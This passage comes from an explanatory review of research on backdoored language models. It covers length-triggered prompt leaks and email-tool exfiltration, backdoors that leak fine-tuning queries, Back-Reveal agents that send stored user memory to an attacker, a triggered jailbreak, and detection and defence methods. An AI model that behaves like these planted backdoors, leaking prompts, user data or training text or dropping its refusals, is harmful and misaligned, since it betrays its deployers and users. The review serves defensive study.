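That is seven points below the clean score, and all the extra mistakes would be on long articles. An owner who tested inputs of every length might therefore notice the backdoor, despite the small losses reported in the paper.

Ninety poisoned examples produced an average success rate of 91.43 per cent (± 8.49 points). Success levelled off near 100 per cent when about 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned. Wen and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs very little influence over the data. Ninety is a small number, close to the 100 poisoned traces that sufficed in *Malice in Agentland*. But their usual training set had only 3,000 clean examples, so 90 was about 3 per cent of the total. The experiment does not show whether 90 would be enough among a million.

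A data supplier also has no control over the rest of the training set, which may contain many long inputs with normal answers. To test the effect of such inputs, the researchers added clean examples that met the length condition and so contradicted the backdoor. With 100 such examples, attack success fell to 78 per cent when the trigger was an exact length and 87 per cent when it was a range, but only to 95 per cent when it was a threshold. A real collection of instructions could easily contain thousands of inputs above a low threshold, far more than the researchers tried. The results are therefore stronger evidence about an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning set than about one who contributes a small part of it.

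### Reciting a system prompt

To test prompt theft, the researchers trained a model to answer long coding questions with a fixed introductory sentence followed by its current system prompt. The poisoned examples used only ten different system prompts, and each test used one that had not appeared in training. A leak counted only if the answer contained the whole system prompt exactly, a stricter standard than the partial overlap reported for the longer prompts in SOS.

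The threshold was 64 tokens, and the results at lengths on either side of it included the following.

| Length of the user's question, in tokens | 60 | 61 | 63 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that leaked the exact system prompt, per cent | 15 | 35 | 55 | 75 | 95 | 100 | 100 |

The leak rate climbed over about seven tokens, whereas a model that had learned the rule perfectly would have gone from zero at 63 tokens to 100 per cent at 64. Questions one token too short still caused a leak more than half the time, and questions one token over the threshold failed to cause one a quarter of the time. In the classification tests, articles one token away from an exact trigger length also partly activated the backdoor. The researchers attribute this to the smoothness of positional encoding. The encoding changes no more between positions 63 and 64 than between any other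 neighbouring positions, so the model has no sharp internal boundary to learn.

The model's opening sentence appeared in the same percentage of answers as the correct prompt, so whenever the model started to leak the prompt, it copied the whole text without error. The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 questions at each length. If so, the 100 per cent at 67 tokens is compatible with a true rate in the mid-80s, but the upward trend is far too steep to be chance.

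The questions did not ask for the system prompt, so there was no reason to expect an unaltered model to recite it. This makes the result easier to interpret than the prompt theft in SOS, which was not compared with theft that relied only on the wording of the request.

Still, a model might give a correct answer without copying the hidden text, because system prompts often begin in similar ways and it could guess a common one or repeat one it had seen before. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the prompts with random strings of letters and digits and searched the web to check that the strings did not appear there. Even ten characters drawn from 26 lowercase letters, 26 capitals and ten digits allow 62¹⁰ combinations, or about 8 × 10¹⁷, so a model that reproduces such a string must have copied it from its input. The copying was less exact than with natural prompts but still highly accurate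 once the question was long enough.

The tests with random strings show that the model had learned to copy whatever system prompt it currently has. The strings also resemble the access keys that some developers put in their prompts. These tests do not show whether the model could copy a prompt of several pages word for word. The natural prompts were realistic instructions, but the results do not break down accuracy by prompt length.

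A 64-token threshold would also make the backdoor easy to notice in a real product. Many customers write more than 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, when they describe a problem. They would receive the system prompt instead of an answer, and the operator would soon hear about it. A higher threshold would affect fewer customers, but the leakage table does not include one.

### A conversation that grows into the trigger

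Chat software usually gives the model the earlier conversation along with each new message, so the input grows every turn. An ordinary user can therefore reach a length trigger just by continuing to talk. Wen and colleagues call this a "time bomb". They trained a model to respond with an instruction to an email tool once the conversation was long enough, and to include the conversation so far in that instruction.

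| Length of conversation, in tokens | Trials | Wrote the email instruction, per cent | Included the conversation correctly, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 500 to 700 | 46 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| 700 or more | 32 | 78.1 | 75.0 |

The 75 per cent figure comes from 24 successes in 32 trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 89 per cent. The scoring was also lenient. To decide whether the email contained the conversation, the researchers compared only its first 30 tokens with the original. That is less than a twentieth of a 700-token conversation, so a model that copied the opening lines and then stopped or made things up would have passed.

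The researchers call this experiment a proof of concept, not a guaranteed way to extract data. They say the result depends on the model, how the software picks tokens, the format of tool calls, and whether the application carries them out automatically. In the test, the model only wrote the instruction to send the email, and the researchers do not assume that a real application would send it. The agents in *Malice in Agentland* carried out their planted actions inside working simulations, which is better evidence that a backdoor can lead to action. MetaBackdoor adds that an innocent user may set off the action without doing anything unusual.

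In both tests, the model leaks text from its current input. The next section covers the theft of training data, which depends on what the model's weights have retained.

### Spacing, padding and layers

A model that reacts to long inputs might be responding to the position number of the last token, the distances between tokens, the amount of text it reads, the size of the stored sequence or something else that changes with length. To separate these factors, Wen and colleagues varied them one at a time in a Gemma model that classified news articles of 90 tokens or more as "World".

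They first kept the text the same and altered the position numbers of its tokens. All the articles were 30 to 60 tokens long, too short to activate the backdoor. Adding 40 or 80 to every position number made no difference, and the model chose "World" for 24.2 per cent of the articles, the natural share. Doubling the gap between neighbouring tokens' position numbers raised the share to 81.7 per cent, and tripling it raised the share to 100 per cent.

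Adding a constant leaves the distances between positions unchanged, so the null result largely follows from the design of rotary encoding, as the formula above shows. The stretched spacing is more informative. With tripled gaps, an article of T tokens spans 3(T − 1) positions, so a 30-token article spans 87 and a 60-token article 177. Nearly all the articles would thus span at least as many positions as a real 90-token input, and all of them activated the backdoor. With doubled gaps, an article needs 46 tokens to span 90 positions. If the lengths were evenly spread, about half the articles would reach that span, fewer than the results imply. The blurred boundary or a surplus of articles near 60 tokens could explain the excess.

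The published results include the effect of stretching only for the backdoored model. Unusual spacing might disturb any model, and testing a clean one would have shown how much of the change came from that. Such a general disturbance is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because it would have to push every article into the one category the attacker had chosen.

The padding experiment tested whether the size of the stored sequence triggers the backdoor. Software often pads short inputs with dummy tokens and tells the model to ignore them. The researchers added 50 such tokens before or after 50-token articles. In both cases the model labelled 26.7 per cent of the articles "World", the same as with no padding, but it labelled every real 100-token article "World". A longer stored sequence is therefore not enough to trigger the backdoor. Together with the spacing result, this suggests that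 the trigger depends on the distances between the tokens the model actually reads.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, at each of Gemma's layers to tell from the last token's internal numbers whether the input had at least 90 tokens or at most 65. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random long input above a random short one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect. Probes at early layers could detect the length in both the clean and the backdoored model. The score fell to 0.90 by layer 34 in the clean model but stayed at 1.0 through the final layer in the backdoored one. The clean model's drop is normal, as Haviv and colleagues found that all their models lost much of their position information in the final layers.

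Wen and colleagues conclude that training preserved the length signal as far as the output. That is plausible, but part of the contrast is built in. The backdoored model gives every long article the same answer, so a probe near the output can recognise long articles by the answer alone. If a quarter of the short articles also got that answer, such a probe would score

0.75 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.875

because it would rank three quarters of the pairs correctly and tie on the rest. The actual score of 1.0 requires some further difference. That could be the length signal, or it could be greater confidence in the planted answer. Of the three experiments, the spacing test gives the best evidence about the cause, because it changed the model's behaviour without changing a word of the text.

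### Persistence and untested uses

The researchers tested whether ordinary fine-tuning would remove the prompt-stealing backdoor by training the altered model to classify news. Its rate of successful leaks fell to about 40 per cent. Its accuracy at classifying news was 91.55 per cent, almost the same as the 91.68 per cent of a model without the backdoor, so accuracy on the new task did not reveal the backdoor.

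The agent backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* survived almost intact after clean training on data that lacked their triggers. MetaBackdoor's trigger is input length, and news articles vary in length. Any that exceeded the threshold would have taught the model to answer long inputs normally, which may be why this backdoor weakened more. The new task also rewarded one-word answers, which would work against reciting a prompt. The experiment does not separate these explanations or show whether longer training, or training on longer texts, would have removed the rest of the backdoor.

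Wen and colleagues say an attacker might also aim to bypass safeguards, but none of their experiments tests this. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), who used a different trigger. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, they planted jailbreaks in four models that activate when a particular word has appeared in the model's own previous answer. After that word appeared, the models complied with 84 to 100 per cent of harmful requests. But the harmless opening question meant to produce the word did so only 22 to 65 per cent of the time. For Llama 2 with the smallest amount of poisoned data, the two steps together would succeed in about 56 per cent of attempts (60 per cent of 93.75 per cent). This makes it plausible that a trigger outside the user's request can switch off refusals, but whether length alone could do so remains untested.

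### ONION, BAIT and STRIP

The researchers tested three existing defences against MetaBackdoor, with mixed results. ONION, an input filter also tested against SOS, looks for and deletes what Qi et al. (2021) call outlier words, but a length trigger has none. At its most aggressive setting, the filter lowered attack success from 100 to 90.5 per cent, and only because the deletions shortened the inputs from 100 tokens to an average of 89.9. The threshold was 90 tokens, so many inputs must have ended up just below it, where the blurred boundary kept the backdoor active.

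BAIT looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues with the same text after many unrelated prompts. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues reported an average detection score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, in their own tests on 153 models. Against the threshold backdoors, the method either found nothing or produced text unrelated to the planted behaviour. It did not flag the clean models.

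The trigger may not be the main reason BAIT failed. Shen and colleagues built it chiefly for attacks with one fixed target text, and it relies on each token of that text making the next one highly probable. In the classification test, the planted output was a category name, which a clean news classifier also produces routinely. The prompt-stealing model would have been a fairer test, because its leaks always begin with the same sentence, but MetaBackdoor reports no BAIT result for it.

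STRIP mixes an input with random texts and checks how much the model's answers vary. If the input contains a conventional trigger, the answer stays the same whatever text is mixed in. STRIP measures this variation as entropy, which is near zero when one first token has almost all the probability and higher when several are likely. Wen and colleagues made 15 mixed copies of each input and averaged the results.

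| Original length, in tokens | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

None of the original inputs reached the 90-token threshold. STRIP mixed in another text, which added about 60 tokens and so accidentally tested the effect of length. The longer inputs ended up well past the threshold, which made the planted answer almost certain. The shortest ended up near it, and for them STRIP could not distinguish the two models. The researchers expect STRIP to do worse when the trigger is an exact length or a narrow range, because the added text could make the input too long to trigger the backdoor.

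They do not claim the attack is undetectable. A defender who knows that length can be a trigger can write inputs with the same meaning at different lengths and look for a sudden change in the answers. They did not run this test systematically, but the STRIP results suggest it would work against a threshold. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives companies the same advice. It also recommends that a person confirm tool calls, which would guard against the planted email whatever triggered it.

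Length is also a much easier trigger to search for than a secret phrase, because a model that accepts 131,072 tokens has only 131,072 possible input lengths. If the trigger is a threshold, a tester can start at 32 tokens and double the length each time, reaching the maximum in 13 tests. Every input above the threshold should activate the backdoor. An exact length would take more work to find, although nearby lengths sometimes activate the backdoor too. The tester must also recognise the planted behaviour. A recited system prompt or an unrequested email is easy to notice, but a wrong category for one article looks like an ordinary mistake until it recurs at the same length. Long inputs also take more computation, and a test that uses only short questions would miss a threshold above their length.

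## Models trained to leak fine-tuning data and session memory

MetaBackdoor made a model copy text from its current input. A model can also leak text that appeared only in its training data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed how the publisher of a base model can exploit this. Before release, the publisher trains the model to leak fine-tuning data. After a company fine-tunes the model on private data, the publisher can recover much of that data by sending requests to the finished product, without access to the company's files or the fine-tuned weights. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University, presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

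The attack recovers queries, the inputs in the training examples. In a customer-service dataset, these could be customers' own messages. Queries can also be the most valuable part of a dataset, because anyone who has them can use another capable model to generate answers.

### Why the data can come back out

Let x be a query and y its answer. Some training software, including the default set-up of the Hugging Face library used in the study, trains the model to predict both, which means reducing

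L = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

The first term trains the model to write the query, and the second trains it to answer. Because of the first term, the model can reproduce many queries word for word after several passes through the data. A chatbot rarely does this in normal use, because it learned the queries as a user's text and writes its replies in the role of the assistant.

The publisher gets around this by first training the model to respond to a secret instruction by reciting queries from the publisher's own dataset. The model seems to learn a general behaviour, writing the kind of text that users wrote in its training data, so after the company fine-tunes it on new queries, it recites those instead. In the main tests, at most 0.28 per cent of the company's queries also appeared in the publisher's data, so the model could not simply have been repeating the publisher's queries.

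Zhang and colleagues also checked this explanation by examining the model's next-word probabilities after a common opening word. In the queries the model had learned, one particular word followed it 16 per cent of the time. After the secret instruction, the backdoored model gave that word a probability of 17 per cent, while a model without the backdoor gave it 6 per cent. Over all possible next words, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities differed from those in the learned queries, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

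### How much the publisher recovered

The tests used four models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The company's private data was either 5,000 examples from Dolly, a set of general instructions, or 5,000 from a dataset that mixes finance questions with general instructions. The researchers scored each output r against the real query x by the length of the opening stretch p that the two had in common:

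match = 2 × |p| / (|x| + |r|)

If both texts have 20 tokens and the first 12 match, the score is 24/40, or 60 per cent. The table gives the best score in ten attempts, averaged over many opening words.

| Model | Private data | No backdoor | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Dolly | 23.5 | 49.4 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 29.8 | 81.5 | 73.2 |
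| Qwen 2.5 7B | Dolly | 27.4 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Dolly | 33.0 | 81.3 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Finance | 19.4 | 38.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Finance | 28.5 | 67.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Finance | 31.6 | 71.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Finance | 38.2 | 76.5 | not tested |

The publisher can plant the backdoor by supervised training on example pairs, then add reinforcement learning that rewards outputs close to a real query. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score in five of six comparisons, once by only 0.1 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the score by about 8 points on Dolly but raised it by about 11 on the finance data, so it was not reliably better than supervised training alone.

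Within each model family, the larger model leaked more. Size was not the only factor, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored as high on Dolly as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

These scores measure only how closely the best outputs matched. To find what share of the dataset an attacker would obtain, the researchers counted the queries that appeared word for word in the outputs. When they had to guess how the queries began, they recovered up to 76.3 per cent of the 5,000 queries. In an ideal setting, where they knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, they recovered 94.9 per cent from the largest Qwen model.

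Both figures required many requests. The ideal result took 200 outputs for every query in the dataset, or about a million. In the more realistic test, the researchers collected 2,000 outputs for each opening word they tried, so trying 50 words would take 100,000 outputs. A company that limits or monitors heavy use might notice, though the researchers did not test this. The attacker also receives many invented queries among the real ones and cannot be certain which are real.

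The realistic setting also somewhat favoured the attack. The researchers drew their list of likely opening words from three public datasets, including Dolly itself. The 30 most common opening words in the other two would have covered 64 per cent of the Dolly queries and 44 per cent of the finance ones. Dolly and the finance dataset are also public, so the models may have been trained on parts of them before. But that cannot explain most of the leakage, because in one test on Dolly, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced 39.6 per cent of the queries with the backdoor and 9.1 per cent without it.

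More fine-tuning by the company made the theft easier. Scores generally rose with each epoch, or pass through the training data, and levelled off after seven or eight. Later training weakened the MetaBackdoor prompt leak, but here such training supplies the text to be stolen and strengthens the model's memory of it. LoRA gave a little protection in Llama 3.1 8B, lowering its score on Dolly from 81.5 to 72.0, but made almost no difference in Qwen 2.5 7B. Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the backdoor, since scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU changed by one point at most.

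### A second study with much lower rates

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, ran the same attack on four models and three datasets and recovered far less. The rates ranged from 0.2 to 5.7 per cent, even though they counted near-verbatim copies rather than requiring exact ones. In half of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the backdoored model leaked no more than a model that had never had a backdoor.

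Several differences in the tests could account for this. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned for three epochs instead of five and collected far fewer outputs. Their maths and coding questions were also much longer, averaging 64 and 170 tokens, compared with 12 in the finance dataset. A longer question gives the model more chances to make a mistake. But the rates were just as low on the finance dataset, which both studies used, so length cannot be the whole explanation. The number of outputs clearly matters, because in a related attack by Furukawa and Oprea, collecting ten times as many raised recovery from 6.5 to 19.3 per cent. The 76.3 per cent therefore shows what a persistent attacker achieved under favourable conditions and is not an estimate of the likely loss from any tampered model.

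In Furukawa and Oprea's own attack, the base model is clean and the attacker contributes some of the fine-tuning examples. When 100 of the 5,140 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, the share of maths questions recovered from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 2.4 to 8.4 per cent. The best filter they tried caught 39 per cent of the poisoned examples, and most of what it flagged was harmless. Getting the base model from a trusted publisher therefore does not remove the risk if strangers can add to the fine-tuning data.

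### Defences and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues first tried to detect the backdoor by asking for training queries in ordinary words. A model without a backdoor revealed 4.6 per cent of the queries, while a backdoored one revealed 26.7 per cent. A second backdoored model revealed only 6.2 per cent when asked this way, but 35.9 per cent when given its secret instruction. The test can therefore provide useful evidence of a backdoor but cannot rule one out. It does not make the model less useful, but it requires a clean model fine-tuned on the same data for comparison.

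They then tried differentially private training, which limits how far any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. A number called ε sets the strength of the guarantee. Apart from a small allowance, removing one example from the training data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The researchers fine-tuned a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 maths problems, with these results in per cent:

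| Training | Correct on maths test | Best match in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 14.0 | 83.0 |
| ε = 100 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| ε = 50 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| ε = 16 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| ε = 8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| ε = 4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The noise almost stopped the leak, but the model lost between 67 and 91 per cent of its accuracy, and training took about one and a half times as much memory and time. Even at the weakest setting, ε = 100, the leak and most of the maths ability had gone, although the permitted factor there is about 10⁴³, which guarantees practically nothing. Perhaps the noisy training taught the model very little, in which case a better-tuned run might keep more of its usefulness.

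Other work disagrees about how much adding noise reduces performance. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that noise stopped a different attack but removed more than half the gain from fine-tuning in some uses. They also found that the approach of Zhang and colleagues recovered none of the random secrets, such as access keys, in their training data. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls the trade-off favourable when developers combine noise with LoRA. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) proposes a method intended to give a formal guarantee with a smaller loss of performance.

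Zhang and colleagues give little attention to the most practical defence, which is for the company to train the model only on the answers. This removes the term −log p(x) from the loss, so training does much less to make the model memorise queries. In a test on Qwen 2.5 7B, it reduced the best match from 63.5 to 14.3 per cent, below the 27.4 per cent for a model trained in the ordinary way without a backdoor. They present the result as showing what their attack depends on, and still conclude that no defence they tried was satisfactory. They did not measure whether the change made the model worse at its task.

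Training on answers alone lowered near-verbatim recovery in all four of Furukawa and Oprea's tests of their own attack, in one case from 6.1 to 0.8 per cent, but in three of the tests the poisoned model still leaked slightly more than a clean one. It also does not protect private details in the answers, which the model still learns to write. A company could also compare the model's output with its training data and block long matches. Zhang and colleagues suggest this kind of filtering as future work.

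### Back-Reveal and stored user information

An agent may also have access to private text outside its weights and current input. Many agent programs keep a session memory, a store of earlier conversations and user details that the model reads through a tool when needed. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack called Back-Reveal, which uses a fine-tuned model to take information from this store.

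In the scenario, the attacker publishes a model that supposedly specialises in some field. A user downloads it and runs it as an agent with access to session memory and web search. When a question contains certain ordinary terms from the field, the agent reads the stored information and sends it to the attacker's server while still answering the question. The attacker does not need access to the user's computer. In *Malice in Agentland*, the agents leaked details of the current task, whereas Back-Reveal can expose what the user told the agent in an earlier session.

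Zhang and Pei tested Qwen 2.5 7B, gpt-oss-20b and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model in livestreaming, Alzheimer's care and education. They asked each model 1,000 questions containing the trigger in each field, and the models made the planted sequence of tool calls 94.3 to 98.8 per cent of the time. When the trigger required at least two terms, the models made those calls in response to no more than 0.3 per cent of 5,000 general questions. Scores on a conversation benchmark fell by about 1 per cent.

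The low rate of false alarms was measured on general questions from Alpaca, so it is weak evidence of what a specialist would see. People who download a livestreaming model will mostly ask about livestreaming, and their questions will often contain the trigger terms. A tester who asked realistic questions from the field and recorded every tool call would therefore have a good chance of catching the behaviour.

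The experiments ran in a sandbox with invented user data. An attack counted as successful when the model read the memory and then issued a request to the attacker's server. In a real product, permission checks could block that request. The attack works only on agents that have both stored user data and a tool that can reach outside servers.

In longer conversations, the attacker's server can send back text that leads the agent to ask the user for more details, which the attacker can then steal. Zhang and Pei estimate that a user who always cooperates would lose about 7.8 items from a ten-item profile in five turns, assuming that each successful turn reveals two items. The estimate falls to 5.2, 2.6 or 0.8 items if the chance that the conversation continues as the attacker needs is 75, 50 or 25 per cent per turn.

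Their stated formula does not produce the first figure. For full cooperation it gives

expected items = 2 × (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵)

where p is the chance of success in one turn. The measured rates put p between 0.79 and 0.86, depending on which filters are in use, so the result should be between 5.2 and 6.5. The measurements support the claim that the agent will make the planted calls, but give only a rough idea of how much a real person would lose over a conversation.

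The researchers tested two commercial-style filters, which did not solve the problem because they examine the text that search tools bring in, while the data is stolen through what the agent sends out. Zhang and Pei recommend, but did not test, limiting outgoing requests to approved servers, inspecting the contents of each request, and preventing one sequence of actions from both reading private memory and contacting an arbitrary server. They concede that a list of approved servers would make a general research agent much less useful, though a travel company's agent may need to reach only a few booking services.

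### Context, weights and memory

The attacks in this section extract private text from fine-tuning data and session memory, while the earlier prompt leaks extract it from prompts, so a defense that protects one of these sources may not protect the others.

| Where the text is | What it may include | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | System prompt, present conversation, documents just retrieved | Keep passwords and keys out of the prompt; check answers for copied prompt text |
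| Weights | Examples used in fine-tuning | Remove sensitive records before training; train only on answers; add noise; limit bulk requests |
| Agent's memory | Earlier conversations, stored user details | Store less and delete it sooner; restrict who and what can read it; control outgoing requests |

Text stays in the context only while the software includes it in the input. An operator who finds a password in the system prompt can remove it and change the password the same day. Adding noise during fine-tuning would not have protected the password, because a model can copy a prompt it has never seen, as MetaBackdoor showed with random strings.

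Removing a training example from a model's weights is much harder than deleting a record from an agent's memory, which is an ordinary data store outside the model. Deleting the original training file has no effect on a model that has already learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain from a clean base model without the sensitive records. Deleting a record from memory prevents its later theft, but replacing a backdoored model leaves the memory intact for the next model to read.

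Text can also move between these places. When an agent consults its memory, the software copies the stored details into the context, and a company that fine-tunes a model on old conversations puts their text into the weights. Even so, leakage from one place does not reliably predict leakage from another. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) measured leakage from the weights and from the context separately in Llama 2 models. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect on leakage of training data, but in one test it generally reduced how often base models repeated personal details from the conversation.

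These attacks have different victims, though all of them can be called "prompt stealing" because people also use "prompt" for the queries in a training set and the messages in a stored conversation. A leaked system prompt mainly harms the deployer, leaked training queries may expose customers who never used the finished model, and leaked memory exposes the agent's current user. The success rates are also not comparable, because SOS counted copied system prompts, Zhang and colleagues counted recovered training queries, and the Back-Reveal tests counted questions that led to the planted tool calls. A company that treated all three as prompt stealing might rewrite its system prompt and leave its training data and its users' stored details exposed.

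## Attempts to detect and remove planted behaviour

The published checks a company can use on a downloaded model depend on whether it has the original for comparison, only the altered weights, or only the ability to ask the model questions. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested a range of techniques under different kinds of access. Some could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

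### Comparing a model with its original

In a November 2026 study, Khilar tries to recover part of the trigger. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the base model it came from and about six harmless fine-tuned versions of that base. The auditor runs only the base model.

The method relies on the fact that a model can learn to react to a word only if training changes how some of its layers process that word. Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted version. Let x_k be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that matrix, which the auditor measures in the base model. The score

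σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

is the size of the change in the matrix's response to that token. The auditor calculates it for every token in the vocabulary, across several early layers.

These raw scores are almost useless alone, because fine-tuning tends to change the response to the same tokens whatever the training data. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual value in clean models:

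z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) is the token's average score among the clean models and s(k) is the standard deviation of those scores. As an invented example, suppose a common word scores 9 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, so its z is 0.5. A rare word scores only 3, but its clean average is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.25, so its z is 8, which makes it a much stronger candidate for the trigger. In a test on three backdoored models, the method found the trigger in all three with this adjustment and in none without it.

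The output is the token with the highest z in any examined layer, excluding punctuation and very short fragments. This token is usually only part of the trigger, but an auditor can try likely completions of it.

Khilar settled on the formula before designing the triggers for the main test. The method ranked a piece of the trigger first among about 50,000 tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight of them versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium. However, the 14 models used only six trigger phrases, with two or three models trained on each from different random starts. If the phrases count as the independent trials, six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61 per cent. The method also succeeded on six versions of a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the total because the model had learned the underlying task poorly.

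The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. The auditor flags any model whose highest z exceeds the highest value in clean models. At first the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a different recipe from the comparison models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. But with only six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39 per cent.

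These models had at most about half a billion parameters, and all learned one artificial task. The agents in *Malice in Agentland* had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Khilar cites a different detector that also uses only a model's weights. Its chance of ranking a backdoored model above a clean one fell from 100 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 65 per cent at 7 billion. Guessing would give 50 per cent. TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, likewise concluded that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models.

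An attacker who knows the formula can also defeat it. Khilar built several such attackers, and the method still worked against some of them. Two reduced its success to zero, and one of these did so without weakening the backdoor or lowering clean accuracy. In that attacker's models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but not in the combined ranking. A longer list of suspects would have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would produce.

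Detection also depends on the type of trigger. MetaBackdoor has no trigger word to find, and SOS changes only the embedding table, which Khilar's method does not examine.

The method in *Watch the Weights* (2025) also compares a model with its base. In its original tests, according to Khilar, it flagged between 56 and 100 per cent of the prompts that activated a backdoor and at most 1 per cent of harmless prompts. When Boisvert and colleagues tried it on agents, it flagged almost every harmless task, so a low false-alarm rate in one setting may not carry over to another.

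In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron (a single unit inside a layer) in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model. They found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, including some with planted backdoors.

### Using only the altered model's weights

Often the company has no trustworthy original model, or does not know which one the publisher used. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, February 2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models. It uses the same memorisation that exposed private fine-tuning data, because the text a backdoored model has memorised may include the trigger. The scanner runs the model under many settings to extract such text, then looks for phrases that receive an unusual amount of the model's attention.

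Khilar reports that this approach, using 510 settings, detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. The true detection rate on similar models could be anywhere from about 74 to 95 per cent. Earlier attempts had done much worse. In a public trigger-finding competition, mathematical search methods recovered about 16 per cent of the triggers, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

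Khilar calls the Microsoft result the standard that a method reading only weights should meet, but did not run the two methods on the same models, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Microsoft's scanner does not need a set of clean models, which is a practical advantage. It does need the weights and the tokeniser (the software that divides text into tokens), so a customer cannot use it on a model available only through a paid service. AI News points out that the scanner does not repair models, and that the main option after a positive result is to discard the model.

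In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an agent by editing its weights directly, without the retraining that other attacks require (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that agents running on the most capable current models can identify the anomalous edits. *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found most of them, and that the researchers had not observed anyone using the technique in a real attack.

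Inspecting weights is a promising use of agents, since doing it by hand is slow and few companies have anyone who can. But an isolated edit is easier to notice than the effects of training, which may be spread across millions of weights. Khilar cites another experiment from November 2026 in which a frontier model could not tell from a fine-tuned model's weights what the model had learned. Microsoft's result therefore probably does not apply to trained backdoors, which make up most of this research.

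### Asking questions

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method for people who can see only a model's answers. The tester asks an ordinary question, sends the model's reply back as a new question, and repeats this up to ten times. Each request includes no record of the earlier ones. An automatic check stops the chain if a reply contains language associated with the planted behaviour.

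The study used six models, each in its original form and with a set of backdoors added by fine-tuning. The table shows how many of the 20 chains, each starting from a different question, raised an alarm.

| Model | Parameters, billions | Backdoored copy, of 20 | Clean original, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
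| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

Only 23 of the 120 chains in backdoored models (19.2 per cent) raised an alarm. Hasan and Hossain argue that the low rate matters little because a defender needs only one success per model, and by that standard they detected five of the six backdoored models. Repeating each question ten times worked for only one of the 120 question-model pairs, and that question closely resembled some of the triggers.

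The same standard also flags the clean Llama model, which raised more alarms than its backdoored copy. Both false alarms occurred because the model mentioned surveillance in a harmless context. Hasan and Hossain note that stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still detected the same five models. But they found that cut-off by looking at these results, so it needs to be tested on other models.

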